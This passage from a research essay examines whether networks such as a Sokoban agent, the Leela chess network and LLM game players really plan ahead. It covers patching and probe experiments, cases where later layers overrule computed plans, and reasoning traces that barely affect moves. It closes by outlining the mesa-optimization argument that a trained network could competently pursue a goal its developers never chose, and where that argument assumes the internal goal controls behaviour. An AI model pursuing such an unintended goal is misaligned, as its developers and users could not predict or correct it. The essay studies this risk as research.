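The measure rises from −1 to +1 between about 10 million and 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through training. But it reaches +1 as soon as *a* is positive and *b* is negative, however small they are. Both weights keep growing long afterward, to a size of about 0.5 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, so the mechanism may still be weak at 19 million steps. A useful comparison would use copies of the agent from before 10 million steps, from about 70 million steps, when most of the benefit of thinking time has appeared, and from the end of training.

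Emptying all 96 channels would avoid the need to identify the path channels in every copy. The group's automated method labels a channel only if it predicts future moves with an AUC above 0.95. In an early copy, few channels might meet that threshold even if the network already stored a rough plan, and emptying only those few would make the plan look unimportant.

Researchers would have to test every copy on the same critical states, keeping only those where both the early and the late network choose correctly with their memory intact. If reflexes took over during training, emptying the memory and zeroing the extension kernels should each spoil fewer of these moves in the late network than in the early one. If the planner became faster instead, emptying the memory would do less harm, but the late network would still depend on its extension kernels.

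FAR AI, the research organization where Taufeeque and colleagues work, has publicly released some of the material for this work, a collection of trained DRC and ResNet models called *learned-planner*. A note on the upload refers to "all the checkpoints" without specifying whether these include copies from early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points. Using an automated method, they found 28 to 36 box-movement and agent-movement channels in each, along with similar extension kernels. The networks therefore seem to plan in much the same way, but they could still differ in how often a reflex would have produced the same move.

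## Look-ahead in a chess network and how much of its play it explains

Leela's policy network keeps no memory between moves, so researchers can't erase a stored plan from it or give it thinking steps, as they did with the Sokoban network. Any look-ahead has to happen in a single pass through its 15 layers. The first evidence that it does came from Jenner and colleagues, who disturbed information on the squares of future moves and found that Leela's preference for the right move often collapsed. However, they chose puzzles in which quick responses were likely to fail, so their result doesn't show how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on look-ahead.

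### Selecting puzzles that reflexes would probably fail

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated automatically from human games. Each puzzle has one winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the "third move" is the second move by the side that plays first. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White mates on the third move by moving a rook to h4.

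The researchers selected difficult puzzles using Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as Leela. They discarded every puzzle in which this network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, so that there was a correct line to look for inside Leela. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because an unpredictable reply would make the third move unpredictable too. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

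This selection changed the results substantially. Erik Jenner, who led the work, recalled that early experiments on unfiltered tactical puzzles were noisy and often showed small effects. The results became cleaner as soon as the group removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve, many of which he thought had been easy enough for pattern matching. If he is right, Leela relies on look-ahead more in some positions than in others, as it would if a planner handled some positions and reflexes handled the rest.

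The filter also raised the share of puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Nearly all the effects that Jenner and colleagues measured are much stronger in these same-square puzzles, so their averages mainly describe how Leela handles sacrifices.

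Leela might still solve some of the selected puzzles by reflex, because it has far more room to store patterns than the tiny network that misses the move. The selection also leaves out puzzles that Leela fails. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that in some of these, later layers override a tactical move that earlier layers had found.

### Disturbing the square of a future move

Activation patching requires an altered copy of each position. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They kept those in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's rating of that move hardly changed, then picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The alteration spoils the winning move for a reason that the weak network mostly fails to detect.

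The researchers then ran Leela on the original position but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered copy. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela gives that move.

In the knight puzzle, overwriting the altered square, h6, has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the square where the rook will deliver mate, h4, becomes important. By the late layers, most of the effect has shifted to g6, where the knight is about to land. Averages over the whole dataset show the same progression.

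In layer 10, overwriting the landing square of the third move lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. This is more than three times the effect of the most influential square in each puzzle outside the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Overwriting that square lowers the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

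The average includes puzzles in which disturbing the future move makes no difference. Jenner told Filan (2024) in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that such puzzles remain even after the filtering. His group examined some of them by hand and could explain the missing effects, but he conceded that readers might not find the explanations convincing.

The chess evidence also lacks a successful steering experiment. Jenner told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but so do random changes of similar size. His group had not made Leela choose a different move by adding a direction. Researchers can write a new route into the Sokoban network, and the agent will follow it. They have shown that Leela needs information about a future move, but not that it would follow a different plan.

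### The attention heads that carry the information

For the rook's arrival on h4 to influence the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. In a transformer, attention heads do this. Each head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. Leela has 360 heads, and Jenner and colleagues found that patching the output of one of them, L12H12, has a much larger average effect than patching any other.

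In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in attention head L12H12 connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all 4,095 other weights to zero has a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the connection lowers the log odds by less than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information in those puzzles, or Leela's choice of move may not depend on it.

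Other heads seem to compute what a piece would do after it arrived. Each head's weights follow the legal moves of one type of piece, and the researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The researchers tested these heads on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. If the third move would bring a rook to h4, for example, they blocked the information the rook heads carry away from h4, except to the square the rook would come from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about what that piece would do on that square.

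These percentages measure losses of confidence, not changed moves. A drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%, which may well be low enough for another move to overtake it. But the same drop lowers 90% only to 67%, and Leela would still play the same move. So the 60% is not the share of moves that look-ahead decides, even within the selected puzzles.

### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe modeled on L12H12. It takes the landing square of the first move, *t*₁, and gives every square *y* a score,

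(*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*₁)),

plus a constant. Here *h* stands for the activations on a square, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. The highest score marks the predicted landing square of the third move. After layer 12, the prediction is right in 92% of puzzles that the researchers had held back from training. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the information comes from what Leela has learned. The high accuracy depends partly on the selection, since every puzzle has a forcing line that Leela plays correctly. In an ordinary position with several reasonable replies, there may be no single third move to predict.

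### From selected puzzles to ordinary play

If look-ahead decided the move in all of the selected puzzles and in none of the others, it would decide the move in 2.5% of the original 900,000 puzzles. The true share could be much higher, because Leela may also look ahead in puzzles that the weak network finds easy. It could also be lower, because some selected puzzles show no effect. Lichess chooses its puzzles for their tactics, so the share of puzzles can't be taken as the share of moves in a game.

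Jenner has said that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. He told Filan his best guess is that look-ahead always runs to some extent, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely. On that view, Leela would already get the move right by reflex in many positions, without look-ahead.

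Researchers could test this guess by repeating the head ablations on random positions from complete games. They would count how often Leela's top move changes and use a strong engine to measure how much worse each new move is. If Jenner is right, probes should often find future moves in positions where the ablations leave the top move unchanged.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because Leela treats these cases differently.

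For the fifth move, the effect of patching is strongest when the player sacrifices a piece on the third move, the opponent takes it, and the fifth move goes to a new square. The effect almost disappears when the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The ordering is the same for the third move. Recaptures are often obvious, so Leela may need less look-ahead to prepare for them, although Cruz does not test this explanation.

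The seventh move seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Patching that move's square has a small effect, and a probe predicts the square only slightly better from Leela than from a network with random weights. Such weak look-ahead probably determines few of Leela's moves.

L12H12 also carries information from these later moves. It responds most to one sequence, in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player next moves to a different square. The head responds to this sequence at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so Leela seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances into the future. The mechanism is still specialized, since L12H12 matters more in puzzles that lead to checkmate and a neighboring head, L12H17, matters more in the rest. In some types of puzzle, no single head has a strong effect.

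Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. He needed puzzles in which Leela gave at least a 30% probability to each of two first moves and was confident about how each line would continue. Only about 600 of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles met all his conditions. In many of them, overwriting the landing square of the third move in one line made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

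This shows that Leela's support for each first move depends partly on that move's own continuation. It doesn't show that Leela compares the two outcomes. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so weakening one move raises the others even without a comparison. Suppose Leela gives 45% to each of two moves and 10% to the rest. If patching lowers one of the two by 1 unit of log odds relative to every other move, its probability falls to about 23% and the other's rises to 63%.

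Jenner described to Filan a test that avoids this problem because it used Leela's estimate of who will win. In a few positions with two ways to force mate, his group disturbed the first move of one or both. The estimate still favored a win if one route remained, but disturbing both lowered it sharply. If each route had added to the estimate independently, disturbing either one would have lowered it. The result looks more like a network that represents either route as sufficient. The group tried this only briefly and not systematically, so it remains a promising observation.

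### A test on composed chess problems

Cruz acknowledges that his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Earlier, p.b. (2024) tried to separate the two by testing whether Leela represents its winning moves as winning. The test appeared in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the online forum LessWrong whose author uses only those initials.

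The test uses Leela's second output, a value estimate that gives the probabilities that the player will win, draw or lose. The same 15 layers produce both this estimate and the policy. A forced mate is a certain win, however many pieces the player is behind, so if Leela chose the first move because it had followed the line to mate, its estimated probability of winning should be close to 100%. The estimate could remain low if Leela chose the move because similar moves had often been good in similar positions.

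This reasoning requires look-ahead to affect both outputs, and there is evidence that it does. When Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the winning probability instead of the move, they found similar effects. Disturbing the third move's square lowered Leela's estimated probability of winning and also made it less likely to play the right move.

The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in normal games, so a network that depends on familiar patterns should do badly on them. The critic removed problems with unusual rules and checked the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish, which left 54,424. Many of these have several winning moves, and the challenge is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was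 not trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in a little over half of the mates. But its average winning probability was about 40% for the mates it solved, compared with about 30% for those it missed. This probability also depended strongly on material, and its average fell to zero when White was too far behind in pieces, even if Leela had picked the winning move.

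These averages could arise even if Leela rarely found the mate. As a rough calculation, suppose that its winning probability is 95% when it has found the mate and 30% otherwise. An average of 40% would then mean that it had found the mate in about 15% of the problems it solved. The real share may be smaller, because the solved problems may have looked more favorable for White. The post by p.b. also compares the full distributions of winning probabilities for solved and unsolved problems and finds no large difference. If Leela had found many of the mates, there should be a distinct group of very confident estimates.

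The critic also argues from the fact that Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas people find longer mates harder because they have more moves to calculate. The critic's explanation is that composers of short mates have fewer moves in which to be clever, so they make the first move more surprising. If so, the result shows that the first move's familiarity affects Leela's success more than the length of the line does. It doesn't rule out look-ahead in problems where the first move is unfamiliar.

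Leela's confidence in solved mates also stayed near 40% whatever their depth. For long mates, low confidence would be expected even if the network looks ahead. A mate in four takes seven moves as Jenner and Cruz count them, which is near the limit Cruz found. A mate in two takes only three, well within the range where Jenner's group found strong effects, so low confidence there is harder to explain. One possible reason is that a composed problem can give Black several defenses, each requiring a different mate. A network that follows only the most likely line could represent one of these mates and still lack the information needed for certainty.

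### Jenner's reply

Jenner replied that many of the problems may be too hard for Leela to work out. It would then find the first move partly by luck, because the right move happens to look natural. His group had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles in which even the weak network found the first move, so the two datasets differ in how often the first move can be found without look-ahead.

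| | Jenner and colleagues | p.b. |
|---|---|---|
| Source of positions | Human games | Composed problems |
| Positions after filtering | About 22,500 | 1,895 |
| First moves that a weak network finds | Removed | Kept |
| Leela's confidence in its later moves | At least 50% on each | Not required |
| Opponent's replies | One likely reply at the start | Any number |

The reply led to several predictions. If Leela guesses many of the composed problems, disturbing future moves should have smaller effects on those problems than on Jenner's puzzles. The weak network should give the correct first moves a noticeable probability. And after finding the right first move, Leela should often go wrong later in the line. Jenner offered to test his predictions if the critic shared the dataset, but neither reported results in the exchange.

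The last prediction would be especially useful because researchers could check it without editing the network. They would play Leela's first move and the best defense, then see whether Leela completes the mate. If it usually failed, guessing would be the likely explanation. If it usually succeeded despite an initial estimate of a 40% chance, information about the later moves apparently didn't affect that estimate, which would count against look-ahead in these problems.

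The critic had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected the objection that this would select problems on which networks do badly. Any choice of test positions partly determines the result, because look-ahead appears common in positions that defeat a weak network and rare in positions where natural moves often happen to be right.

Jenner and the critic have fairly similar views on how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic grants that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and occasionally on look-ahead. But the critic also believes the test rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's skill, and Jenner doesn't think one set of unusually hard problems can rule that out.

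### Patterns that span several moves

They also disagree about what Jenner's experiments detect. The critic argues that Leela may have learned patterns that extend over several moves. In the knight puzzle, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is promising when the enemy king is on h8, another piece guards g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions. For instance, the sacrifice fails if a black knight guards h4 or a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check.

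A network that used this pattern would need information about whether the rook could move to h4. Overwriting the information on h4 would therefore disrupt its choice of move, just as it would in a network that looked ahead to the rook move. The critic concludes that Jenner's methods can't distinguish the two networks, even in principle.

The critic distinguishes learned patterns from look-ahead by how a network would handle a new situation. Suppose the training games never included a bishop dropping back to block this mate. A network that had learned the pattern would still recommend the sacrifice, even if it had also learned how bishops move. If the network looked ahead instead, it would evaluate the position after the rook move, apply what it had learned about bishops in general, and find that the mate fails.

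Jenner doubts that there is a sharp boundary between stored patterns and an algorithm. A network might learn about the block only for a rook on h4, for rooks anywhere on the h-file, or for any rook mate. It might also apply the same knowledge when a bishop gives mate, or when a rook traps a queen instead of a king. Each step makes the pattern more general, and the most general version begins to resemble an algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and expects that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. He cites the attention heads as evidence of some generality, because they do the same job across a broad range of positions. Cruz's later finding that L12H12 works at several distances into the future is further evidence of generality.

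The critic accepts that there may be a spectrum but thinks it contains a turning point. A network that stores patterns improves by storing more of them, whereas one that has learned a search algorithm needs much less stored knowledge. So at some stage of training, a general algorithm should start to replace the patterns, as happens in small networks trained on toy tasks. The critic doesn't think Leela has reached that stage. Jenner would also place it below such a point, but he doesn't see why the change should be sudden.

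Under the definition of look-ahead used for the Sokoban network, how Leela acquired the knowledge doesn't matter. Leela is looking ahead if it represents the rook's move to h4 and uses that representation to choose the knight move, even if it can do so only in familiar positions. The choice is a reflex if Leela only registers that h4 is unguarded, as one feature of the board among many. The probe and the rook heads favor look-ahead, because they pick out where a particular piece will go and what it will do there. But a detailed enough pattern of board features could contain much of the same information.

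The critic proposed a thought experiment to distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Its trainers would remove one tactical theme from the mate-prediction examples but keep it in the move-choice examples, so the network would still know how to play the combination. If it could look ahead, it could follow its own moves to the end and recognize the mate, whereas a network relying on patterns would have no example connecting that theme with a forced mate.

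Jenner thought that success would depend on how broad the missing theme was. A network might easily fill in one narrow theme but fail if its trainers had removed every mate on the back rank. Success would also depend on how much computation the two outputs shared, since knowledge learned for choosing moves could carry over to predicting mates without any look-ahead. Removing themes of increasing breadth from several networks' training data would show how far each network generalizes. Jenner and the critic could then argue from measurements, though they might still disagree about how much generalization counts as look-ahead.

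## Plans that are computed but do not decide the move

Leela may also work out a winning move and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports thousands of chess puzzles in which the winning move is the network's first choice partway through its layers but not at the end. Similarly, some language models that play board games write out long lines of play that barely affect their moves.

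### Reading a move from each layer

Leela's policy head, the output stage that turns activations into move probabilities, normally takes only the last layer's output as input. The researchers use a method called the logit lens to find out what Leela would play after an earlier layer, such as layer 10. They set the later layers' contributions to zero and pass the rest to the policy head. The method needs no extra training, which matters because a decoder trained to reproduce Leela's final output would hide any differences between the layers' outputs.

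The researchers ran a tournament between these readouts, in which each readout always played its top move. They number the layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. The table gives each readout's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, on a scale specific to this tournament. It also shows results for one puzzle in which Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4.

| Readout | Elo rating | Rook sacrifice on g4 | Rook to f1 | Rook to h1 |
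|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 908 | 71.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 88.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 86.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 61.0% | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| Final output | 2268 | 12.1% | 40.4% | 23.0% |

Stockfish puts Black about six pawns ahead after the sacrifice and roughly level after the other two moves. Leela's value estimate also gives Black a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and less than 1% after either alternative. The final policy still ranks the alternatives above the sacrifice.

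A readout from an intermediate layer such as layer 10 is hypothetical, because Leela never chooses its move from that layer's ranking. Throughout the middle layers, the ranking of moves is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking, so a correct move could rank first in an early readout by chance. Each puzzle has many readouts where this could happen.

### How many solutions Leela forgets

The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer finds the solution but the final output does not. On a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, Leela's final output solves 88.6%. The paper's steering results, described below, imply that about 450 of the 1,140 puzzles it fails are forgotten. That is about 40% of its failures and between 4% and 5% of all the puzzles.

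For a larger sample, the researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, which produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles are 27% of the two groups combined, but this is not a failure rate because the count excludes puzzles that no layer solves. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of several sizes.

In the larger sample, 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and more than three-quarters begin with a check. Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, in 68.3% of cases. Leela sometimes prefers the wrong move by a very small margin. In one puzzle with a forced mate in two, the final output gives the winning queen sacrifice a probability of 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%.

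### Whether there was a plan to overrule

An early layer could also find a sacrifice by reflex, without any look-ahead. Early and middle layers tend to favor aggressive moves, and most of the forgotten solutions are checks and captures, so a simple preference for such moves would sometimes pick the right one. If the final layers then preferred a safer move, they would be replacing one reflex with another rather than overruling a plan.

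To check for look-ahead, the researchers ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in the line, the player's second, had a clear effect in 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for this test. A probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Leela therefore usually represents the continuation of the move it rejects.

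The researchers also tested whether the early solution depended on that information. They selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. They then cut attention head L12H12's connection from the third move's square to the first move's. The winning move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other connection instead. Also cutting the corresponding connection in a second head raised the share to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

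In at least a third of these puzzles, Leela seems to have needed look-ahead to find the solution it later dropped. The true share may be higher, because the same information can travel by other routes. But the test doesn't rule out reflex as the explanation for the rest, so 8,648 is an upper limit on the number of overruled plans in this sample.

### The shift toward safe play

The researchers suspected that the final layers favor safety. To measure this, they used the formulas with which an old version of Stockfish scored features of a position, such as the safety of a king. For every legal move *m*, they calculated how much the move would change a feature, Δ*c*ₘ. They then averaged these changes, weighted by the probability π(*m*) that a layer's readout gives each move:

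Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) · Δ*c*ₘ.

If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 40% to one that reduces it by 0.1, its score for king safety is 0.08.

The researchers applied this measure to 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. In the early and middle layers, the policy favors moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, it puts less weight on these aims and more on protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. All four scores end at similar values, although the researchers warn that scores for different features are hard to compare.

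This trend alone doesn't show that a preference for safety causes the forgetting, because the later readouts also play much better and good moves may tend to be safer. The researchers therefore steered the network by calculating which direction of change in the activations would most increase a safety score, then moving the activations the opposite way. They chose the strength of each edit on half of the general puzzles and tested it on the other half.

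The best edit reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats. At layer 13, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best overall, Leela solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. The edit recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 71.7% in the larger sample. Random edits of the same size did much worse.

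Layer 13 matters because most of the forgetting happens in the next layer, which is the last. Each layer first exchanges information between squares through attention, then processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top-ranked move after the last exchange, so only the final processing step can displace it. That step can only reweigh information each square already has. An edit at layer 13 directly changes the last layer's input, so no layer in between can weaken the effect.

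The same edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore solutions the network had already found. It makes Leela play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles. The edit does have a stronger effect on forgotten puzzles, as we would expect if Leela had already computed a plan that wasn't affecting its move. However, Leela still gives the solutions to these puzzles an average probability of 17%, so a modest increase may be enough to make it play them, whether or not a plan produced them.

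Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by applying the edit while also cutting the connections that carry the plan. The cut should undo many of the recoveries if the edit works by releasing a suppressed plan, but leave most of them intact if the edit only adds aggression.

### A harmful reflex or a useful correction

A network that stopped at layer 13 would be far weaker in ordinary play. The final output is rated almost 600 points above the readout at layer 13, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% in games between them. Safer play may not account for all of this gain.

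In the forgotten puzzles, the change is clearly a mistake even by the standard of Leela's training, which teaches the policy network to match the moves that tree search examines most. When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the readout at layer 13 was closer to this training target than the final output was. Training would therefore have corrected the mistake if such positions had come up, but the researchers think they most likely never did.

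A preference can survive training because it helps on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late preference for safety lowers the training loss by 0.1 in 99% of positions and raises it by 2 in the other 1%. On average it still lowers the loss by 0.079, so training would keep it. A network that could tell the two kinds of position apart would do better still, but the harmful positions are so rare that training does little to teach the difference. On this account, the late preference is a useful correction that also suppresses some correct plans.

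The last layers' preference may not be strictly a reflex, because the paper doesn't identify how they compute it. They might respond only to the current board or use a represented future move. For example, a sacrifice looks bad to a player who sees the opponent capture the piece but not what follows. If the last layers give too much weight to that capture, a shorter look-ahead is overriding a longer one.

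The paper also bears on the argument that Leela should be confident of winning if it has found a forced win. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimated chance of winning averages only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones. Weighting its estimates after each legal move by how likely Leela is to play that move gives 23.0% for the forgotten puzzles, close to the 21.6% average. The value estimate therefore seems to reflect the moves Leela is likely to make, including the wrong ones. This could explain at least part of its low confidence in the composed mates that p.b. collected, since Leela may have given substantial probability to other moves even when it ranked the right one first.

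### Written search in four-in-a-row

Language models can plan in writing before they choose a move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this written planning determines their play. In the study's version of four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4×9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analyzed the 14 whose complete reasoning they could read.

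Researchers used GPT-5 to convert each of 9,696 written deliberations into a tree of the moves it mentions, and checked a sample against trees made by people. The trees are shallow, and their longest line averages between 1 and 3.5 moves depending on the model, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often a model won.

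They then compared rules for predicting a model's move from its tree. All the rules score positions with the same simple formula, which counts features such as three in a row. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. The full-tree rule scores the final position of each written line and works backward, assuming that each player picks the best option.

Suppose one move leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Another leads to a position worth 3, which the best reply reduces only to 2. The myopic rule picks the first move, and the full-tree rule picks the second. The myopic rule predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. When the rules predicted different moves and one was correct, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

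The researchers also deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models, had each model choose its move again, and counted how often the move changed. In every case in the table, they also removed the concluding paragraphs. Removing only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves.

| Reasoning the model could still read | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
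| Only the shallow paragraphs about the chosen move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Shallow and deeper paragraphs about the chosen move | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Nothing about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the move, but almost all of the effect comes from the shallow paragraphs. The deeper paragraphs could still have influenced what the model wrote in the shallow ones. For example, a model may follow a long line of moves and then write in a shallow paragraph that the first move is strong. That judgment would remain after the deeper paragraphs were deleted. To rule this out, researchers would have to delete the deeper paragraphs as the model writes them and let it continue from there. The averages could also hide a few critical states in which the deeper lines decide the game.

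Human players seem to use deeper lines than the language models do. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same game, in which a tree-search model predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did. The study estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, and further as they gain expertise. These depths are only roughly comparable with the language models', because the study inferred people's search trees from their moves, whereas the models' trees come from the text they generate.

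### Faulty reasoning and good moves in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models on tic-tac-toe. Their best model chose an optimal move in about 76% of positions, up from 8% before training. Its written reasoning could be wrong even when its move was right. In one position, the model won as X by taking the center, which completed the middle row. It said the move completed a diagonal, but O already held one end of that diagonal.

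In another position, the model was playing O and wrote that O would take a certain square, X would have to block in the center, and O would then win. But X already held the center, and the model miscounted the pieces. Nagar and Tan note that the move was still optimal. However, X wins on the next turn whichever of the two empty squares O takes, so both moves count as optimal, and playing one of them is little evidence of how the model chose.

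These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the move fails to match the reasoning. Measurements inside the model provide broader evidence. A probe for strategic situations, such as having to block a line, was no more accurate after training than before, even though the model's moves had improved greatly. This suggests that the model learned better reflexes. But Nagar and Tan measured the model before it began to write, so they would have missed any plan it formed while writing.

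### Values that agents represent but do not follow

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap outside board games, in language models that navigate a small grid. The researchers trained a probe to read from a model's activations which step would bring it closest to the goal. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best step but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states.

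This is weaker evidence of an overruled plan than the chess results. The probe learned from correct answers, so its success shows that the activations contain the necessary information, not that the model compared the steps. Editing the activations along the probe's direction had only small and inconsistent effects on the choice, so the model may never have used the information in the form the probe reads.

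### Why the Sokoban agent follows its plan

Editing the Sokoban agent's plan usually changes its move, and when the agent falls into the longest corridor traps, it has not overridden a better plan. Several differences between the systems might explain why Leela and the language models differ from the Sokoban agent, but none of these explanations has been tested.

The architecture may play a part. The DRC runs the same three layers at every tick, and its next-action channels read the move from the path channels. Leela's layers each have their own weights, and much of the information about later moves reaches the first move's square only around layer 12. The last layers can therefore learn separate move preferences and apply them after most of the look-ahead is finished. The Sokoban ResNet also has a fixed sequence of layers, so reading out its move after each layer would help test this. If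 the architecture is responsible, some solutions should appear in the ResNet's earlier layers but be missing from its final output.

The tasks also differ in how often ignoring a plan leads to a worse result. If a Sokoban agent makes a single push that leaves the level unsolvable, it loses the large bonus for finishing, and no other system corrects its moves. In Leela's training games, tree search can correct many of the policy network's mistakes. Positions in which only a sacrifice wins are also rare, so the network's preference for safe moves does little harm to its results.

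Nagar and Tan suggest that the reward in tic-tac-toe depends on the move and not on whether the reasoning behind it is accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Sokoban agent's reward doesn't depend on the accuracy of its plan either. The difference may be that tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions and visible cues are often enough to identify the best move, whereas in Sokoban the right push can depend on a box at the other end of a corridor.

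Chen and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the myopic play in four-in-a-row. Language models may be unable to carry values back through a long written tree, or they may have learned to react to obvious threats instead. They may also be right to rely less on their deeper lines, because errors about the position accumulate with every imagined move. Training data could also matter, because language models learn from text in which people discuss games and may learn the form of a search separately from the ability to use one. The Sokoban agent was not trained on anyone else's plans, and it developed its own only because they helped it earn reward.

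Researchers could test the effect of rare punishment while keeping the architecture fixed. They would train DRC networks on levels with a tempting push that is fatal in half of the levels for one network and in only 1% for another, then check for states where the path channels hold the winning push but the agent makes the tempting one. If such states appeared mainly in the 1% network, the training levels alone could produce plans that the agent computes but does not follow. If neither network had such states, the architecture would become a more likely explanation for these plans.

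## What partial control implies for mesa-optimizer risk

If a learned preference can overrule a plan, as it seems to in Leela, we can't predict a network's behavior just from the goal its planning serves. This complicates a well-known argument about AI risk. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced mesa-optimization and argued that a trained network could competently pursue a goal its programmers never chose. One step of their argument assumes that the goal inside the network controls its behavior.

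### The argument and the step that assumes control

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer did any searching. In machine learning, the training process is an optimizer, and the reward it increases is the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to select plans is its mesa-objective.

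Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer, especially on varied tasks where search works better than a fixed set of rules.
2. Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can produce a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective, as long as the outputs in training are good.
3. The mesa-objective determines how the trained network behaves. (This step assumes that the internal optimizer is in control.)
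4. In new situations where the two objectives favor different actions, the network competently pursues the mesa-objective.
5. If the network is capable enough, this can cause serious harm.

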